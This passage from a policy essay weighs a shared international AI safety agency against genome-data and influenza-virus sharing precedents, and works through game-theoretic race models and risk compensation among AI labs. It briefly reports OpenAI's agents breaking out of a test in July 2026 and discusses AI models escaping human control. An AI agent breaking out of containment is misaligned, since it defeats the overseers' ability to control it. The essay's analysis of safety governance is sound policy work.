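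The public project sped up. It concentrated the work in five large centres, bought the same machines and moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003, with a draft due in 2001. The Wellcome Trust also increased its funding.

Competition from Celera also strengthened the commitment to sharing. When members of Congress asked in June 1998 why taxpayers should fund a project that a company was willing to do, Collins pointed to the daily release of data, which Celera did not offer. Waterston doubted that the principles would have had as much impact without Celera.

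But Celera did not have to follow the Bermuda Principles, because it had its own investors. It used the public project's data while charging for access to its own, which probably slowed later research. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite a study by the economist Heidi Williams that compared genes first sequenced under the Principles with genes that Celera had kept in its database. The openly released genes received 20 to 30 per cent more scientific citations, and companies and researchers developed more diagnostic tests from them.

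### How influenza viruses reach vaccine makers

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. A clinic takes a swab from a patient and sends it to a national influenza centre, which identifies the virus. The centre forwards unusual or representative viruses to one of a few reference laboratories, known as WHO collaborating centres, in cities such as Atlanta, London and Melbourne. Scientists there compare viruses from around the world and help WHO decide twice a year which strains the next vaccines should protect against. These centres and other laboratories then prepare versions of those strains that grow well in a factory and supply them to manufacturers.

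WHO founded the network in 1952, and for more than 50 years countries sent samples without a treaty or contract. They received useful information in return, but many could not afford the vaccines.

### Indonesia stops sending samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills most of those it infects. Indonesia had 199 human cases between 2005 and 2015, and 84 per cent of the patients died, according to *Physician's knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding seasonal influenza*. No other country reported as many deaths.

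Indonesian officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a virus their country had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. *History of scrub typhus in Indonesia* adds that researchers had presented results from Indonesian samples without the government's knowledge. Indonesia complained that poor countries were giving away viruses and then could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

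Indonesia claimed the viruses as its sovereign property. It relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets each state decide who may use genetic material from its territory and on what terms. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) called the general claim to sovereignty plausible, because no treaty in force at the time required Indonesia to share the viruses. But it considered the biodiversity treaty a poor fit, because the treaty was meant to help countries conserve their plants and animals, while Indonesia was trying to get rid of the virus.

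The United States replied that WHO's revised health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, required countries to share samples without preconditions. The regulations require states to provide "public health information", and lawyers disagreed about whether that includes virus samples.

For most of 2007, scientists had little or no access to new viruses from the country where H5N1 was killing the most people. This made it harder to tell whether the virus was getting better at spreading between people, and to keep diagnostic tests and possible vaccines up to date. No pandemic followed, but the network could easily have missed the start of one.

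In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia still refused to share its virus samples. In May WHO's member states asked its director-general to propose a fairer system, and in September Indonesia resumed some sharing. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* suggests that the health minister was also trying to impress voters by standing up to foreign powers, while Western governments feared giving in to "viral blackmail".

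A country that withholds a virus may lose its bargaining power once the virus spreads abroad. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign scientists to get samples of the Zika virus. Once Zika had spread to Puerto Rico, a US territory, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control could get samples there, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* explains.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

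WHO's members took four more years to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under it, countries send WHO's network the viruses that could cause a pandemic. Laboratories that study these viruses should credit the scientists who supplied them and invite those scientists to join the research.

A company that wants the viruses has to sign a contract with WHO. Vaccine makers typically promise to donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or to reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. These contracts are legally binding even though the framework is not, so WHO's members created binding duties for companies without first ratifying a treaty.

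Manufacturers also help pay for the network. The framework set their total annual contribution at half of the network's running costs, or about $28 million. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes the payments as not obligatory but reports that most companies pay. It also reports that some companies are frustrated because they feel WHO does not listen to them about how to spend the money.

In 15 years, WHO has signed 17 supply contracts that cover about 11 per cent of expected pandemic vaccine production, according to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. If the world's factories made 500 million doses in the first few months of a pandemic, WHO would receive about 55 million to distribute. Without the contracts, poorer countries might have to wait until richer ones had bought all they wanted.

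There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies or their governments would keep these promises. In early 2021 India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccine when infections rose at home, although an Indian manufacturer had promised doses to an international scheme. A government could do the same with influenza vaccine, even if a company had agreed to supply WHO.

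The framework has not stopped countries from withholding viruses either. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had refused for more than a year to send American laboratories samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu.

The bargain has also weakened because scientists can now make a virus from its published genetic sequence without receiving a sample. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework does not count sequences as biological material, so they do not come with the same contract. A company could therefore use a sequence to develop a vaccine without promising WHO any doses.

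### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members are trying to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left out the details of how countries would share dangerous viruses and bacteria, their genetic sequences, and the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO and would donate at least half of that. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

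Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. Their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though WHO reported significant progress. They plan three more rounds between January and March and hope to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing whether to leave influenza out of the new system.

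The main dispute is much like Indonesia's. Developing countries want companies to sign standard contracts before they receive samples or sequences. The European Union opposes this, and its chief negotiator has criticised the approach as "transactional". In September Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." Cullinan (2026) reported the exchange in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. African governments also want regional centres to keep control of the data.

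Richer countries have asked for anonymous access to sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would let researchers start work quickly, but WHO would not know which companies had used a sequence and owed something in return.

### Conditions on funding for AI research

Coral argues in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* that the genome project is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. The project's grant conditions would suit a shared safety agency. The agency could require everyone who used its money or computers to publish their tests, code and failed experiments within a month, except any that could help an attacker. University researchers who needed the computers would probably accept.

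The frontier labs are more like Celera, because they can use published safety research without giving anything back and have investors to pay for their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A grant from the £27 million Alignment Project would not persuade a lab to hand over an unreleased model.

Governments have more influence as customers. A group of states could refuse to buy any model the agency had not tested. That might matter to a lab that wanted contracts with their health services and tax offices, but the lab could still decide the business was not worth the delay from testing.

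Excluding a state would also work less well than it did in 1997. The genome project could proceed without Germany, but an AI safety agency that excluded the United States would lose its best chance of studying most frontier models.

### A guaranteed return for labs and governments

An agency could offer labs something they want, as WHO does with influenza viruses. For example, it might collect confidential reports of attacks on AI systems from many countries and build difficult tests that no company has seen. A lab would get the reports and detailed test results only if it signed a contract to provide each new model a month before release. To strengthen the incentive, member governments could accept the agency's tests in place of their own, sparing the lab a dozen separate examinations.

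This would give the agency a firmer claim than AISI had in September 2026, when it lost access to one of Anthropic's models. But the agency would still need a promise from the host government. A contract with a company would not override an American order to withhold a model, just as WHO's contracts might not override a ban on vaccine exports.

States without frontier labs could contribute records of cyberattacks, reports of accidents and test questions in their own languages. In return, the agency could guarantee them early warnings and defensive software. This exchange is the closest parallel to influenza surveillance, because the records are easy to copy, become more useful when combined, and come from countries that need help. The members should agree on what contributors will receive before they start sharing. Kenya, for instance, might object if a company used its Kiswahili test questions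 to improve a product and then sold that product to Kenyans at a high price.

Access to frontier models is much harder to negotiate than access to virus samples or genome data. A laboratory can send a virus or publish a sequence at little expense and still have it afterwards. A frontier model is a commercial and military asset, and even testing it on the company's own computers can delay a release or reveal abilities that the government wants to keep secret.

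The two sides also need each other less in AI than in influenza. Vaccine makers wanted Indonesia's viruses, and Indonesia wanted vaccines it could not make. The United States has most of the leading models and many of the people who know how to test them. Other countries can offer it reports of attacks, customers and some essential parts of the chip supply chain, but American officials may think they can get these without giving an agency access to anything.

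A general bargain would also take a long time to negotiate, while labs release new models every few months. WHO signed its vaccine contracts one company at a time. An AI agency could start the same way, with a single lab whose government allows it to sign.

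## Whether shared safety knowledge lowers the risk when labs race

Suppose a shared agency gets its contracts, finds a way to make AI models much less likely to escape human control, and gives the method to every frontier lab. A disaster could still be almost as likely as before. Some labs might not use the method, and those that did might respond to the added safety by developing AI faster.

### Finding a method and getting every lab to use it

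A safety method is a public good, and public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that efforts simply add up, as with greenhouse gas cuts, where a tonne counts the same whoever cuts it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other cases, in which the outcome depends only on the best effort or only on the worst.

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classifies states' shared problems in much the same way. His examples, according to Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), include deflecting an asteroid and eradicating polio. A single successful space mission would protect every country, whereas polio could spread again everywhere if one country failed to stop it.

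Only one team needs to find a safety method, so a well-funded agency that attracts the best researchers could help a great deal. But all the labs must then apply it, because one careless lab can cause a disaster that harms everyone.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good most when only the best effort counts, since everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. They neglect it less when the worst effort determines the result, because anyone who does too little also loses out. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Pooling research therefore deals with the case in which free riding is usually worst.

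Labs may be less willing to adopt a method than this suggests, because a lab that skips a precaution may release its model first, whereas no country gains by keeping polio. Barrett has a separate chapter on problems like this, where states have to agree on what they will not do. An agency that only does research cannot provide such an agreement.

Nobody knows how much precaution is enough for AI. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which people had to contribute enough to reach a target without knowing exactly how high it was. This uncertainty was especially damaging when the lowest contribution decided the result, because nobody could make up for one person who gave too little.

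### Two labs and one shared method

Suppose two labs each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. The agency then offers them a method that halves a lab's risk if the lab keeps working at the same pace.

| What the labs do | Lab A's risk | Lab B's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
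|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the method | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Both use it at their old pace | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Only Lab A uses it | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Both use it and speed up | 8% | 8% | 15.4% |
| Both use it and double their pace | 10% | 10% | 19% |

These numbers are invented, and they assume that accidents at the two labs are independent. They still illustrate how much of the benefit depends on what the labs do next. If both labs adopt the method but then speed up until each runs an 8 per cent risk, they lose about three-fifths of the improvement.

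Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. As long as the risks are small, a lab's yearly risk is roughly the danger of each step multiplied by the number of steps it takes. A method that halves the danger therefore doesn't lower the yearly risk if the lab takes twice as many steps. Large improvements are harder to offset than small ones. If a method cut the danger by 90 per cent, the lab would have to take ten times as many steps to cancel the gain, and it probably wouldn't have the chips or staff.

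Making a careful lab safer does little to lower the combined risk if another lab is careless. If Lab A has a 1 per cent risk and Lab B a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is 10.9 per cent. Making Lab A perfectly safe would reduce this only to 10 per cent, but halving Lab B's risk would reduce it to about 6 per cent. An agency should therefore focus on the riskiest labs, which are also the least interested in its work.

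A good method might also attract new competitors. Five labs with a 5 per cent risk each would have a joint risk of 22.6 per cent, which is more than the original two had without the method.

### How a race affects a lab's precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

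A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. But the cut also makes the win it already had a 1/*n* chance of getting more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that figure is above 1. For two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) with μ = 1, *s* = 1/2, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

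The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Nobody can measure enmity between labs or say what μ would be for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

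Armstrong and colleagues did not include a shared safety agency in their model, but it is easy to add one whose research reduces how much precautions slow a team down. If a method halves the speed a team loses by taking precautions, it also halves the speed the team gains by skipping them. Mathematically, this is the same as doubling μ, which moves the two bitter rivals from the first row of the table to the second. In this model, shared research therefore lowers the risk whatever the teams know about each other, even though they are still racing and nobody has made them adopt anything.

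### Methods that make recklessness less dangerous

A shared safety method can make a risky choice less dangerous without reducing what a lab gives up by being careful. Labs may then be more willing to take the risk.

AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) takes the term from Paul Christiano. A lab whose safety tax falls can keep the extra safety or trade some of it for performance.

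Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, built by Robert Trager and four co-authors. The model's curve shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve, so the company can have a safer system with the same performance, a stronger system with the same risk, or something in between. Competition pushes companies towards the stronger system, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

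If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they can't easily turn extra safety into performance, so a safety breakthrough lowers the risk. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because companies that are holding back have more room to speed up.

Frontier labs are probably somewhere between the two. A shortage of chips limits what they can train, but they also hold some models back. For instance, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in September 2026. If it had sold the model to everyone because a shared method for blocking misuse was available, each user would have posed less risk, but there would have been many more users.

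According to Modeling Cooperation, the total risk in the model could end up higher than before the breakthrough, but this is highly unlikely in practice. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe take the possibility more seriously in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft.

In one model, two states race to use a new technology that they understand better over time. In each period a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use its most powerful version, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can use it without danger.

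In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is slightly ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states can wait, and use only the weaker version if the state behind catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both use their most powerful versions straight away.

If safety research reduces the danger of the powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, calculated from the rules and settings that Stafford and colleagues give. Researchers would have to reduce the danger to around 5 per cent to make the race nearly as safe as it was when both states were afraid to use the technology.

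The jump is so large partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. A real lab can add safeguards gradually, or release an AI model to a hundred customers before a million, so its total risk would probably change more smoothly. The 4 per cent figure also assumes that the two states settle on the safest behaviour the model allows, but they might not have been that patient to begin with.

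Stafford and colleagues found that this problem is less likely between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous versions. Making those versions safer then reduces the total risk. They suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a small improvement until they can offer a large one. A shared agency would find this advice difficult to follow, because its members would expect results and a lab already taking the risk would have to go without a method that could help it now.

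### What happens when labs know who is ahead

A shared agency that tested every frontier model would learn which labs were close to each other in the race. If it published the scores, the labs would learn this too.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which the leading team always wins, however small its lead. They found that teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is just behind will drop precautions to stay in front.

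Real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added a number, *m*, that measures how decisive a lead is. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety. If state 1 leads state 2 by *d* in performance, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 73 per cent when *m* is 10.

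When *m* is low, a state gains very little by cutting safety, so both states are careful. The race usually becomes more dangerous as *m* rises. In one simulation with high enmity, publishing both states' capabilities made the race safer when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small lead matters a lot.

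Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented the rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 also provided reliable information, and it started a space race because it showed that the two countries were close in capability.

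Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how likely it is to have an accident.

The capability gap between the leading American and Chinese models is small, so publishing it could be harmful if both governments thought a lead of a few months would decide the race. But the companies already publish most of their own scores, and anyone can try the released models. The agency would add more information by reporting on unreleased ones. It could tell each lab about its own model's faults and keep capability comparisons confidential, though member governments would probably want to see the comparisons.

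Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the losing side can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, before anyone had won the race. Each state is exposed to its rival's carelessness as well as its own, so its own precautions protect it less and it takes fewer of them. In the version where neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, with enmity at 0.9, states choose 45 per cent less safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count, unless they were already at the maximum.

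### What economists found in 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more of the industry's resources go into speed as more companies join the race. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

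In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, but above the same critical number of companies it makes AGI more dangerous. Free research from a shared agency would be a little like extra resources, because a lab could move some of its own safety staff to other work. The agency would therefore have a reason to worry about the number of labs, which it has no power to change.

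All these models assume that labs or states know they are in a race, but the United States and China may not agree that they are in one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it to compete.

### Evidence from cars, reactors and AI labs

The best evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, and it is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than those without them and had accidents at about the same rate. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws had saved lives, and they saw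 no clear sign that drivers had become more careless.

Modeling Cooperation accepts that people usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risk, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. It expects AI companies to offset more because they are competing with each other, face no strict regulation, and other people bear much of the harm. A driver has less reason to offset the whole gain, since getting home two minutes earlier matters little.

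Nuclear power is a closer comparison. American plants used Halden's research on cracks in metal to shorten their shutdowns and produce more power, but the NRC had to be satisfied that the remaining safety margin was large enough. A regulator can therefore let a company use part of a safety gain to increase output while requiring it to keep the rest.

No one seems to have measured risk compensation at AI labs well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, but it is hard to know what OpenAI would have released without it. A researcher would need to see a lab's internal decisions before and after it adopted such a method, and separate the method's effect from those of new chips, new rivals and customers' demands. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay, explains the theory without claiming that it applies to any particular field.

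Labs are also entitled to some of the benefit. If a method lets a company release a useful medical model a year earlier at no greater risk, patients gain. But the lab chooses how to divide the gain between speed and safety, and its choice affects people who will never use the model.

### Why cheaper safety can make a slower pace easier to agree on

Supporters of pooling can reply that labs and governments don't have to keep racing as these models assume. Shared research may change what they are willing to agree to.

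Suppose a precaution is worth $1 billion to each of two labs if both take it, but a lab that takes it alone loses $3 billion to its rival. A lab should agree only if it is more than 75 per cent sure the other will keep its word. If shared research cuts the loss to $500 million, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent. The example leaves out any extra profit a lab could make by cheating while its rival keeps its word. If that profit is large, the labs will also need inspections or penalties.

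Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but suggests that other factors may matter more. A government might reject a precaution designed by a foreign body even if it would not make the government's AI systems any less useful.

Promises may help too. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. In the *All It Takes Is One* experiment, even non-binding pledges helped people reach the target, especially when the outcome depended on the smallest contribution. This is mildly encouraging for agreements like the Paris declaration, although the people in the experiment were not competing for a market worth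 hundreds of billions of dollars.

States could also exchange knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is. A shared agency could offer a similar bargain to several states at once, giving its best containment methods to governments that limit the most dangerous experiments. The United States already has many of those methods, so this offer would work better on states that are behind.

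Finally, working together may reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and merging teams partly for this reason, and less enmity lowers the risk in every version of their model. American and Chinese researchers who had spent two years testing containment systems together might find it easier to persuade their governments that the other side wanted to avoid an accident. Either government could still speed up in secret, so an agreement on pace would also need better ways to monitor large data centres.
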